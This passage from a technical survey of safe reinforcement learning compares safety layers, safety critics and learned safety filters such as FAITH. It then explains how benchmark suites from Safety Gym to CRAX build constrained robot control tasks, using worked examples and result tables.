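The safety layer relies on the assumption that one action, or a few, can keep the system within its limits. This assumption is false for the braking car from the previous section, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the layer predicts a tenth of a second into the future, the predicted distance is about 28 metres whatever the driver does. A layer that requires a distance of at least 1 metre therefore accepts every action until the car is about 3 metres away.

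By then the correction may be physically impossible. If the signal in the earlier example is 0.98 and the sensitivity is only (0.05, 0), the formula gives λ = 52 and a corrected first component of −1.6, which a motor limited to values between −1 and 1 can't produce. The derivation assumes that at least one available action keeps the signal within the limit, which isn't true in such a state.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and reply that a suitable margin deals with inertia. Their results with a spaceship, which has to slow down before it can turn back, support this for the speeds it reached. But a fixed margin has to be large enough for the highest speed. If the car always starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle, it will stop 30 metres short when travelling at 10 metres per second. The margin should depend on speed, which amounts to predicting several steps ahead.

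Safety critics and the unrolling layer make such predictions, but the learning problem is harder. The safety layer trains on data that directly records how the signal changed after each action. A critic learns from its own predictions for later states, so errors can spread from one state to another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety layer's violations in their tests to its short-sightedness and linear approximation, and Recovery RL's violations to estimation error in the critic.

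### When the policy and the correction disagree

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot with an obstacle between it and its target. The task policy drives towards the target until the critic's score crosses the threshold. The recovery policy then backs the robot away, the score falls, and the task policy drives forward again. The robot can remain stuck at the edge of the danger zone even after both policies are trained, because each acts correctly by its own objective but neither objective leads the robot around the obstacle.

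Their remedy is an extra reward for the task policy when its action points in the same direction as the recovery policy's, with more weight where the predicted danger is greater. They then tested the task policies without the recovery policy:

| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy only | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Recovery policy and extra reward, first version | 22.2 | 4.3 |
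| Recovery policy and extra reward, second version | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The two versions differ in how the extra reward increases with danger. With either version, the task policy learned to avoid more of the danger by itself, with a small loss of reward. But the extra reward couldn't replace the recovery policy during training, because the task policy learned to be safe only gradually.

Some methods avoid part of the conflict by letting the policy learn from the effects of corrections to its actions. Recovery RL uses relabelling for this purpose, and Dawood and colleagues train their policy to maximise the return of the scaled action. In videos from Dalal and colleagues, the safety layer corrected the spaceship less often as training went on because the policy had learned to avoid the walls.

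### Critics that forbid too much

The safety critics above predict the risk of an action assuming that the current policy, usually with its corrections, chooses the later actions. An action may therefore look dangerous only because the policy is still bad at handling the result. Suppose a step onto a narrow bridge leads to a fall 30% of the time under the current policy, but would do so only 2% of the time under a policy trained on the bridge. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the method rejects the step. It then collects no new experience on the bridge, so the policy doesn't improve there and the critic gets no data that would lower its estimate.

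Srinivasan and colleagues encountered a form of this problem. Data from early, reckless policies made cautious actions look unsafe, because reckless actions had followed them. They therefore trained the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it had screened the actions. They also kept training it on the new task, which made the critic less pessimistic and so raised the four-legged robot's reward. The screened policy could still be too cautious on the cube task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately overestimate danger, which could make the problem worse, though they found that a looser limit let the policy learn faster.

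A pessimistic critic can work well. Wang and colleagues compared a critic that predicted the risk of acting at random with one that predicted the risk of following a trained recovery policy. The first led to higher reward and lower cost. They suggest this is because its predictions decreased evenly with distance from an obstacle, while the second critic's were irregular. Their navigation task had room to go around most obstacles, so forbidding too much may have done little harm there, but on a narrow bridge it could rule out the only short route.

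A more direct solution is to train the critic to predict the danger that would remain if every later action were as safe as possible, instead of the risk under the current policy.

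## The case for separating safety from the task with a learned filter

Whether a robot can still avoid a collision depends on its motion, its brakes and the position of the obstacle, not on the task or the skill of the current policy. Supporters of a separate safety filter therefore propose to learn once which states are feasible, block only the actions that would take the robot out of them, and let the policy pursue reward alone. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues note that one filter can serve any number of policies, provided the robot's dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same.

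This approach also helps with the narrow bridge from the previous section. The filter can allow the first step onto the bridge even if the current policy would fall later, because the filter can take over before the fall.

### Which states can still be saved

Let h(s) be the *harm* in state s, a number that is positive during a violation and larger for a worse one. The *safety value* is the worst harm still to come if the robot makes its best possible escape:

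V*(s) = min over policies of max over k ≥ 0 of h(s_k), starting from s₀ = s

A state is feasible if V*(s) is at most zero. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that safety problems of this kind take a maximum or minimum over time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a sum. A long safe stretch therefore can't make up for one crash.

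Suppose a car at position x is driving at speed v towards a wall at position 1, and its maximum braking is 1. The harm is x − 1, which is negative before the wall and positive beyond it. The car needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so

V* = x + v²/2 − 1

At position 0.5 and speed 1, V* is 0 and the car can stop exactly at the wall. At position 0.6 and the same speed, V* is 0.1. The car is 0.4 from the wall but needs 0.5 to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.45. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for a car between walls at −1 and 1, where both |x| and |x + v|v|/2| must be at most 1.

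Coasting for a tenth of a time unit takes the car from the first state to the second. A filter must therefore reject coasting at position 0.5, even though position 0.6 would pass a check of position alone. The safety value also provides a margin that changes with speed, unlike a fixed safety distance. At speed 0.5 the car needs a distance of only 0.125 to stop, so the filter can let it drive on to position 0.875.

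### Learning the safety value

The safety value has its own Bellman equation, in which s′ is the state that follows action a:

V*(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V*(s′)}

The worst harm ahead, V*, is the larger of the present harm and the worst harm after the best next action. From position 0.6 and speed 1, a tenth of a time unit of full braking takes the car to position 0.695 and speed 0.9, where V* is still 0.1. Coasting for the same time would raise V* to 0.2, so braking is the better action. Since 0.1 is larger than the present harm of −0.4, V* is also 0.1 at the starting state.

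Engineers can solve this equation on a grid of states, but Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five state variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, proposed learning the value by reinforcement learning instead. ("Hamilton-Jacobi" refers to the continuous-time version of the equation.)

The equation isn't a good training target as it stands, because wrong values can also satisfy it. If a network predicts 5 in every state and the harm never exceeds 5, then both sides equal 5 and training has nothing to correct. Fisac and colleagues add a discount factor:

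V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}

This version has only one solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes γ as the probability that the episode continues and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as γ approaches 1.

However, the discount can make a distant danger look harmless. Suppose a violation is unavoidable, and the harm stays at −0.4 until the violation occurs, when it rises to 0.1. With γ at 0.99, the discounted value is negative 23 or more steps before the violation, so the state looks safe. With γ at 0.995, the setting that Oh and colleagues use, the value is negative 45 or more steps before. Rao and colleagues start training with γ at 0.85 and raise it gradually to 0.99.

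The value can never be lower than the present harm, which doesn't need to be learned, so a network can learn just the difference between them. For the car, this difference is v²/2. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this structure and forces the learned difference to be nonnegative. Prediction errors can then make estimates of braking distance wrong, but they can't make the inside of a detected obstacle look safe.

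### Training through a perfect filter

An action is safe if every state that could follow it is feasible. A *perfect filter* leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. At position 0.5 and speed 1, it replaces every proposal with full braking. At position 0 and speed 0.5, it allows a short burst of acceleration.

The main theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns a policy trained with such a filter in place. Apart from technical conditions, it assumes that:

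- every training episode starts in a feasible state
- the dynamics and the reward function don't change over time, and rewards are bounded
- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.

Under these assumptions, the filter prevents every violation during training, whatever actions the policy proposes. An algorithm that converges for ordinary discounted problems also converges for the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of that of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

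The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Suppose that, counting all future reward, accelerating is worth 5, coasting 2 and braking 1, and that only accelerating is unsafe. The filter replaces a proposal to accelerate with coasting or braking, so the policy can get at most 2. A planner restricted to coasting and braking could also get at most 2. The same holds in every state, because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two problems therefore have the same Bellman equation for the best return, and since that equation has a single solution, their best returns are equal.

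The comparison is with the best *safe* policy, and the best unconstrained policy may do much better. Training through the filter can remove the loss caused by filtering but not the loss caused by the constraint itself, which is about 3,210 for the half-cheetah if it may never exceed the speed limit. When Oh and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent", they mean the loss caused by filtering, and the claim is true only of that loss.

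The filter's safety standard is also stricter than a cost budget. A perfect filter prevents even the 25 speeding steps that a budget of 25 allows the half-cheetah. With random disturbances, an action is safe only if *every* possible outcome is feasible. If a gust of wind could push the robot any distance, there might be no feasible states, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### When different proposals lead to the same action

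Training can fail to find a policy's optimum even when that optimum is correct. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose actions above 0.6 are unsafe and the best action is 0.3. Proposals of 0.7 and 0.9 both become 0.6, so they lead to the same reward and next state. An accurate critic therefore scores them equally, and a policy that proposes 0.9 gets no signal to lower its proposal. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

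They illustrate the problem with a simulated quadrotor in a single state. Over 50 updates, the policy's proposed actions never reached the safe set, and the filtered actions would still have missed the best action. An inaccurate critic can accidentally reduce the problem, because its scores may not be equal.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. If the filter executes 0.6, a proposal of 0.9 loses 0.09 and a proposal of 0.7 loses 0.01, so the policy can learn which way to move. This puts a safety term back into the reward, so the separation is less complete in practice than in the theorem. With a perfect filter, though, the penalty needn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes the best safe actions itself incurs no penalty.

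Adding a filter only after training avoids aliasing, but the policy has never learned to work with the filter. Rao and colleagues object that a policy trained without regard to safety keeps trying to cross the boundary, which causes jerky corrections. They calculated exactly how much return is lost for a car between two walls, where the reward peaks at position 1.2, beyond one of the walls. Averaged over starting states, a filter that switched to the safest action lost 0.45 in discounted return relative to the best safe policy, and one that chose the nearest safe action lost 0.30. Both losses are small, given that a single step can earn up to 1.

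The loss of reward was larger on complicated robots. On one version of the speed-limited half-cheetah, a policy with a switching filter had a return of 1,152, while Rao and colleagues' own method, which learns safety and reward in one value function, had one of 2,238. Neither violated the safety constraint. The tests also applied adversarial pushes to the robot's torso, so an overcautious filter may account for part of the difference.

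### Two filters on a car robot

Oh and colleagues tested training through a filter on Safety-Gymnasium's Car, a robot with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a fixed position without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving quickly along a circle and must stay inside a wall. They trained the task policies with soft actor-critic and ran each method with five random seeds.

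They first learned a safety value and a fallback policy that tries to keep the robot safe. They then built two filters from these:

- The *value-based* filter checks the learned safety value. If the value indicates that the proposed action is unsafe, the fallback policy acts instead.
- The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the proposal only if the simulated robot nearly comes to a stop without a violation on the way.

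The second filter is more reliable because a stopped Car is known to be safe, so an error in the learned value can't make the filter accept a dangerous action. It may still reject a harmless action if the fallback policy is poor. It also needs a simulator that predicts the robot's motion accurately. The benchmark provides one, but one may not be available for a real machine.

One baseline was constrained policy optimization, run exactly as Safety-Gymnasium supplies it. The other was soft actor-critic with no filter or cost. Its episodes ended at the first violation, so it also had an incentive to avoid violations.

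The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task during policy training. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same return as soft actor-critic. Constrained policy optimization was far behind after the 100,000 steps allotted to every method, and caught up only with much more training. On Circle, where the budget was 150,000 steps, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered robot runs into the wall when it tries to go fast on this task, and that the filter prevents it from wasting experience there.

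These results support the claim that a filter needn't hinder learning. They don't show how much return the constraint sacrifices, because neither baseline was free to ignore the walls. The higher return on Circle must reflect faster or better learning. The theorem doesn't explain it, since a filter doesn't improve on the best safe policy. The comparison of training requirements is also incomplete. Learning the fallback policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the Goal budget, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. A designer who reuses the filter can spread this extra training over many tasks, but all of it is needed for the first one.

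### FAITH: a filter that is itself a network

Simulating 100 steps before each action is slow, and a perfect filter has no defined output once every action leads to a violation. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, address both problems with a filter network. (They are a different group from the two led by other Zhangs in earlier sections.) Their method has four parts:

1. A *safety critic*, Q(s, a), predicts the worst harm to come if the robot takes action a and then escapes as well as it can. Its training target is (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q(s′, μ(s′))}.
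2. A *backup actor*, μ, learns to output the action with the lowest predicted harm. It supplies the escape action in the critic's target, which saves a search over all actions.
3. The *filter* receives the state and the policy's proposal, and outputs a correction to add to the proposal.
4. The *policy* learns with PPO from episodes in which the filter has corrected its actions. Its reward is the task reward, with no safety term added for the filter.

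The filter learns by minimising

‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where a is the corrected action and δ is a small margin. The first term keeps corrections small. The second penalises actions that the critic predicts to be harmful, and its weight λ rises during training to a fixed maximum.

When the car is at position 0.6 and speed 1, no safe action is left. An acceleration of a, held for a tenth of a time unit, leads to a worst harm of roughly 0.2 + 0.1a. If the policy proposes coasting and δ is zero, the filter minimises a² + λ(0.2 + 0.1a), which gives a = −0.05λ. With λ at 10 it brakes at half strength, and with λ at 20 or more it brakes fully, which is the least harmful choice, so the filter needs no separate recovery mode. But the same calculation applies at position 0.5, where full braking would still prevent the violation, so a filter with too small a λ would brake too weakly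 to prevent it.

The critic, the backup actor and the filter all train on a large store of past experience. Old violations stay in the store, so the networks are less likely to forget them. The backup actor controls the robot for part of some episodes, so the critic also learns what happens after an escape begins. The policy never trains on those episodes. After training, the robot runs only the policy and the filter.

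Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to an ideal version of this filter, but state that the learned version has no guarantee. On a simple braking task with a known solution, the learned version came close to the best safe return. They also trained each method three times on Safety-Gymnasium's Car-Circle task. From each run they chose the safest of three late versions of the networks, breaking ties by return. All the starting states were feasible. FAITH had no violations in the test episodes, while every competing method had some. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time.

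| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.20 | 100% |
| New policy trained through the finished filter | 18.46 | 100% |
| Policy trained without the filter | 8.96 | 98.4% |
| No episodes controlled by the backup actor | 18.17 | 97.7% |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions in place of the filter network | 18.84 | 96.9% |
| Maximum λ at a quarter of the usual value | 18.98 | 95.3% |
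| Maximum λ at half | 18.50 | 99.5% |
| Maximum λ doubled | 17.92 | 100% |

Training the policy without the filter lowered the return by more than half, a much larger effect than any other change. This is the clearest evidence here that the policy has to learn with the filter in place. The second row supports the idea of learning a filter once and reusing it, although the new policy had the same task as the old one. The remaining differences in return are too small to rank with three training runs. The search was 18 times slower than the network.

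### A humanoid that may fall, but not onto people

The hardest tests use a simulation of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Harm is the greatest depth that any part of the body reaches inside a protected region, such as the space around a person. Falling over elsewhere doesn't count as a violation. In Walking-Avoid, the robot starts at rest and follows velocity commands that may lead into the region. In Push-Avoid, the robot is also pushed at the start of the episode.

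Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with an unfiltered walking policy and with filters built from a simplified model of the robot's motion. A setting in the model-based filters limits how quickly the robot may approach the region, and 0 is the strictest value. The results cover 4,096 episodes.

| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
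| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Model-based filter, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Model-based filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In walking tests, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return, and about 2 of the 4,096 episodes were unsafe. The strictest model-based filter was equally safe but kept 86% of the return. In tests with pushes, FAITH had the highest share of safe episodes but kept only 65% of the unfiltered return.

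The robot loses more reward in the second task because staying clear of the region and staying upright often require different actions. A walking robot can slow down, turn or stop and still earn most of its reward. But a robot pushed towards a person may have to step towards them to regain its balance. FAITH's filter blocks that step if the critic predicts a violation, so the robot falls away from the person and loses the reward it would have earned by walking. The filter isn't trained to preserve balance, since falling doesn't count as harm.

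Some pushes may also leave the robot with no safe action. The theorem doesn't cover those episodes, where FAITH reduces return and can at most make the violation less severe. In episodes that were unsafe under every method, the average deepest penetration with FAITH was 40% less than without a filter, but only 7% less than with the best model-based filter, a small difference given how much the episodes varied.

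The constraint probably doesn't account for all of the 35% loss. The strictest model-based filter kept 94% of the unfiltered return and was safe in only about 38 fewer of the 4,096 episodes than FAITH, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. That is too few episodes to plausibly explain such a large difference in average return. FAITH may be sacrificing balance in some cases where a more skilful policy could have stayed upright without violating the constraint. The best safe return for the humanoid is unknown, so the results can't show how much of the loss a better method could recover.

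## How a constrained version of a control task is built

Researchers turn an ordinary control task into a safety test by adding a cost and a budget. The choice of cost and budget affects how hard the constraint is to satisfy, and on some tasks it makes the constraint irrelevant.

### Six steps

1. Choose a base task that an ordinary algorithm can learn. If an agent fails without a constraint, its failure under one reveals nothing about safety. For this reason, Ray and colleagues provide a version of each of their tasks without any dangers.
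2. Add a cost for something that the reward encourages, such as high speed or a short cut through a danger zone.
3. Decide whether the cost is yes-or-no or graded.
4. Decide what the agent observes.
5. Set the budget and the episode length together.
6. Train an agent that ignores the cost, and check that it goes over budget.

The third step affects how many unsafe steps a budget allows. Suppose a robot is halfway between the centre of a round hazard and its edge. A yes-or-no cost is 1 there, a cost that rises evenly from 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre is 0.5, and the square of that cost is 0.25. A budget of 25 therefore allows 25, 50 or 100 such steps, respectively. The yes-or-no cost is easier to interpret because the total is the number of unsafe steps. But it is the same everywhere inside the hazard, whereas a graded cost falls as the robot moves outward, so a cost critic can learn which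 way leads out.

The fourth step is to make sure the agent can detect the danger. The half-cheetah's state already includes its forward speed, so a speed limit needs no new input. A robot among obstacles needs extra sensors. Ray and colleagues use simulated lidar with a separate reading for each kind of object, so the robot can distinguish a goal from a hazard. Camera images are much harder to learn from. Tomilin and colleagues found that on five of the eight tasks in CRAX, their benchmark suite, even unconstrained PPO learned no meaningful policy from 64 by 64 pixel images, so those five tasks fail the first step when the agent relies on camera input.

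Episode length matters in the fifth step because it determines how strict a given budget is. A budget of 25 unsafe steps is 10% of a 250-step episode, 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode and 1.25% of a 2,000-step episode.

### Hazards in a navigation task

One common method is to take a task in which a robot has to get somewhere and add dangers along the way. Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, has three robots. Point turns and moves in a plane, Car drives on two powered wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a series of positions. In Button, it has to press whichever button the simulator highlights, and in Push, move a box to a series of positions. The reward includes a bonus for progress at every step, so the robot doesn't have to find the goal by chance.

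The suite has five kinds of danger:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but shouldn't.
- Vases are fragile objects that it shouldn't touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins are moving objects.
- Buttons are dangers when the robot presses the wrong one.

Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Three robots, three tasks and three levels give 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. Level 1 of Goal includes a vase that the robot may hit without penalty, so the agent has to learn which objects matter. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, which prevents the agent from memorising a safe route.

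In Ray and colleagues' experiments, any step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, however many objects the robot touches. They think the human designer should choose the cost budget, and they use 25 over 1,000 steps in their own tests.

Ji and colleagues kept these robots and tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and added others, including a four-legged Ant and the Circle task that Oh and colleagues later used to test their filters. With the robot at position (x, y) and moving with velocity (v_x, v_y), the Circle reward is

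(x v_y − y v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|)

where r is the radius of the circle. Walls cut across the circle on the left and right, and being beyond them has a cost of 1 per step. No policy can follow the whole circle without a cost, so the conflict between reward and safety is part of the geometry. In Goal, by contrast, a skilful robot can often steer around a hazard with a short detour. Without a constraint, the Ant trained with PPO had an average cost of 45 per episode on level 1 of Goal and 420 on level 1 of Circle.

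*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a similar suite built on the free simulator PyBullet, combines four robots with four tasks and varies the budget. In Gather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, with a budget of 0.2. If each bomb has a cost of 1, the robot may touch one bomb every five episodes on average. In Run, leaving the track and speeding both have a cost, and the budget is 25. An episode lasts 250 steps for the Ball robot and 1,000 for the Ant, so the Ball may be unsafe four times as often. Gronauer trained each robot with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that ignores costs. It exceeded the budget on all 16 combinations of robot and task, by a factor of 2.5 in the mildest case and 39 for the Ant in Run.

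*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added robot arms, a drone, and tasks in which the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected area. It also introduced "ghosts", hazards that move slowly towards the robot. If every hazard is fixed, a robot that starts in a safe place can keep its cost at zero by standing still, but ghosts make standing still unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight fixed hazards with eight ghosts and kept the same cost rule, TRPO's cost rose for every robot they tested. *GUARD*'s 72 predefined combinations of robot, task and danger all have a target cost of zero.

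### Limits on an existing task

The other way to build a constrained task is to restrict how the robot may do the original task, without adding objects. Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits apply to |v_x| for the half-cheetah, which moves along a line, and to √(v_x² + v_y²) for a robot that moves in a plane. The Ant's limit is 2.62 metres per second. If it runs forward at 2.5 and drifts sideways at 1.0, its speed is 2.69 and the cost is 1, although its forward speed is below the limit.

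Setting the limit relative to an unconstrained agent makes the constraint likely to matter, but the limit then depends on how well that agent has learned. The half-cheetah's limit of 3.21 metres per second is half of an assumed top speed of about 6.42. In Ji and colleagues' tests, however, PPO reached a return of 7,014 in episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot must have averaged at least 7 metres per second, more than twice the limit. It broke the limit on 933 of the 1,000 steps.

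The restriction can apply to part of a robot. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball. One joint of a forefinger can normally bend from −20 to 20 degrees, and the constrained version gives a cost of 1 whenever the joint leaves the range from −10 to 10 degrees.

Two other suites add constraints to older control problems in the same way. The Real-World RL Suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, adds limits to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control tasks. For example, a limit can restrict how far a cart may slide while balancing a pole. Safe-control-gym covers the same balancing problem and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. According to Ji and colleagues, its users can specify constraints and disturb the robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, so they can test whether a controller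 stays safe when the robot differs from the one it trained on.

Zhao and colleagues criticise safe-control-gym for its very simple dynamics, but simple dynamics sometimes allow a researcher to calculate the best safe return exactly, as Rao and colleagues did for their car between two walls.

### CRAX: eight tasks at three levels

CRAX, from June 2026, uses both recipes. It runs on MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator for graphics processors, and by default simulates 2,048 copies of a task at once. Tomilin and colleagues compared its speed with Safety-Gymnasium's on three tasks that both suites offer. CRAX peaked at around a million steps per second on two of them, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000 on all three. A standard CRAX training run therefore has 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for Safety Gym's two simpler robots.

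The table shows the combinations of task and robot in CRAX's main tests. The budget is 25 in every case.

| Task and robot | What has a cost | Form of the cost | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point | Touching obstacles or entering hazards | Yes-or-no for contact; graded by depth for round hazards | 12, 16 and 20 hazards | 1,000 |
| Circle, Point | Leaving the boundary or entering hazards | Yes-or-no for the boundary; graded for hazards | Boundary at 1.125, 1.05 and 0.975, with 0, 1 and 2 hazards | 1,000 |
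| Push, Point | Same as Goal | Same as Goal | Goal moves at 0, 0.3 and 0.6 | 2,000 |
| Velocity, Humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | Yes-or-no | Limit at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline speed | 2,000 |
| Height, Humanoid | Rising above a height limit | Graded by height | 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 metres | 1,000 |
| Pathway, Walker | Stepping in hazards or falling | Squared depth; fixed cost for a fall | Gaps of up to 6, 4 and 2 metres between hazards | 2,000 |
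| Lift, Spider | Putting restricted feet on the floor | Yes-or-no for each foot | 2, 3 and 4 of its 6 feet | 500 |
| Reach, robot arm | Overlapping hazards | Yes-or-no for each hazard | 4, 7 and 10 hazards | 200 |

With w as a weight that the designer chooses, the main formulas are:

round hazard: w × max(0, 1 − distance from centre / radius)
hazard on the pathway: w × max(0, 1 − distance from centre / radius)²
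height: w × max(0, height − limit) / δ
speed: w if speed > limit, otherwise 0

Here δ is a constant that sets how steeply the height cost rises. If the humanoid's centre of mass is at 1.20 metres, it is below the limit at level 1, 0.05 metres above it at level 2 and 0.20 metres above it at level 3. The cost at level 3 is therefore four times the cost at level 2.

The speed cost doesn't increase in this way. CRAX limits the Ant's speed to 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second at levels 1, 2 and 3, or 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times the baseline. An Ant that always runs at 2.0 metres per second has no cost at level 1. At levels 2 and 3 it has the full cost on every step, although it exceeds the limit by only 0.03 at level 2 and by 0.69 at level 3. CRAX also offers a graded version, w × max(0, speed − limit), which would make this Ant's cost 23 times as high at level 3 as at level 2.

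An Ant episode lasts 100 seconds (2,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each). Within the speed limit, the robot can cover at most 262 metres at level 1, 197 at level 2 and 131 at level 3.

The Ant's baseline is probably not the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches, although Tomilin and colleagues describe it that way. The Ant's level 1 limit, 2.62 metres per second, is the same as in Safety-Gymnasium, where it represents half of PPO's top speed. In Ji and colleagues' tests, an unconstrained Ant exceeded this limit on 944 of 1,000 steps. Most likely, CRAX uses Safety-Gymnasium's limits as its baseline. If so, the three levels are about 50%, 37.5% and 25% of the speed that PPO can reach, and even the easiest is a severe restriction.

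### When the constraint changes nothing

A constraint *binds* if it rules out the best unconstrained policy. If it doesn't, it leaves the highest achievable reward unchanged, and the task is an ordinary one with an unused cost signal. The sixth step is meant to detect this, and two of CRAX's level 1 tasks fail it. Tomilin and colleagues report that unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 20.2 on Height and 15.0 on Pathway, both within the budget of 25. On Pathway, PPO also stayed within budget at level 2, with a cost of 21.8, and exceeded it only at level 3, with 36.7.

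The cost formula probably contributes to the result on Pathway. At level 1, the gaps between hazards can reach 6 metres, so the robot encounters few of them. When a foot lands a tenth of the way into a hazard, squaring the depth reduces the cost from 0.1w to 0.01w. A robot that ignores the hazards can therefore accumulate very little cost.

If a policy trained without the safety constraint stays within budget, the constraint can't explain another method's low return. On level 1 of Pathway, PPO stayed within budget and had a return of 8,262, while FOCOPS, a constrained method, had a return of 877. The best safe return is therefore at least 8,262, and FOCOPS fell short of it by at least 7,385. Three other constrained methods had higher returns than PPO, which must reflect differences in training.

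The result of the check also depends on the agent. On level 1 of Height, soft actor-critic without a constraint exceeded the budget that PPO had met. Even if one unconstrained agent stays within budget, the constraint may still bind, because a different policy may get a higher return by being less safe. Running several unconstrained algorithms and using the one with the highest return would make the check more reliable.

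Exceeding the cost budget doesn't prove that reward and safety conflict. On level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's Push task, Ji and colleagues' Point robot had a return of 0.82 and a cost of 58 when trained with PPO, which is unconstrained. With RCPO, a constrained method that uses a multiplier, the return was 4.35 and the cost was 23. PPO exceeded the budget without learning the task well, so its high cost did not bring a high return.

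A constraint can also be so strict that the task is no longer useful for comparing methods. On level 3 of Lift, the six-legged Spider has to walk while keeping four feet off the floor. Five constrained methods stayed within budget, but none had a return above 0.1, while PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 136. The results don't show whether the robot is unable to walk on two legs or the methods failed to discover how.

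If a budget is too loose to constrain the policy, a designer can often lower it instead of rebuilding the task. Lowering it from 25 to 10 on level 1 of Pathway, for example, would rule out PPO's current policy. Tomilin and colleagues made the budget adjustable and tried values of 15, 25 and 35.

### The suites compared

The table covers the five suites with the most detailed designs. The budgets are those in the developers' own tests.

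| Suite | Base tasks | What has a cost | Budget per episode | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box | Unsafe contact or entering a hazard; yes-or-no | 25 over 1,000 steps | MuJoCo |
| Safety-Gymnasium | The same tasks, plus circling, running and robot hands | Hazards, walls, speed or joint angles; mostly yes-or-no | 25 | MuJoCo; Isaac Gym for the hands |
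| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Circling, gathering, reaching goals, running | Leaving a safe zone, touching obstacles or bombs, speeding | 0.2, 10 or 25 over 250 to 1,000 steps | PyBullet |
| GUARD | Reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing, defending | Touching or entering fixed or moving hazards | 0 | MuJoCo |
| CRAX | Navigation, running, walking and reaching with an arm | Hazards, boundaries, speed, height or foot contact; yes-or-no or graded | 25 over 200 to 2,000 steps | MJX |

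### Why scores don't carry over

Suites often use the same name for different robots or tasks. Safety Gym's Car steers by coordinating two driven wheels, while Gronauer's Car has four wheels and a steering angle. The policy controls 17 joints of CRAX's Humanoid but only 6 of GUARD's, because Zhao and colleagues fixed its arms in place. In Push, the robot pushes a box in Safety Gym, a ball in GUARD and a block in CRAX. GUARD's ball can roll away, and CRAX's goal moves at the higher levels.

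Even a robot carried over from one suite to another may behave differently. When Ji and colleagues moved the Point and Car robots from Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium, they changed the robots' physical parameters to reduce excessive oscillation. A policy's return in Safety Gym therefore does not reliably predict its return in Safety-Gymnasium.

On level 1 of the Goal task with the Point robot, unconstrained PPO had a return of 26.3 and a cost of 48 in Safety-Gymnasium, compared with 36.6 and 100 in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues added more goals and denser hazards to the CRAX version so that it would remain difficult with much longer training. Halving PPO's cost would meet the budget of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium but would still leave the cost at twice that budget in CRAX.

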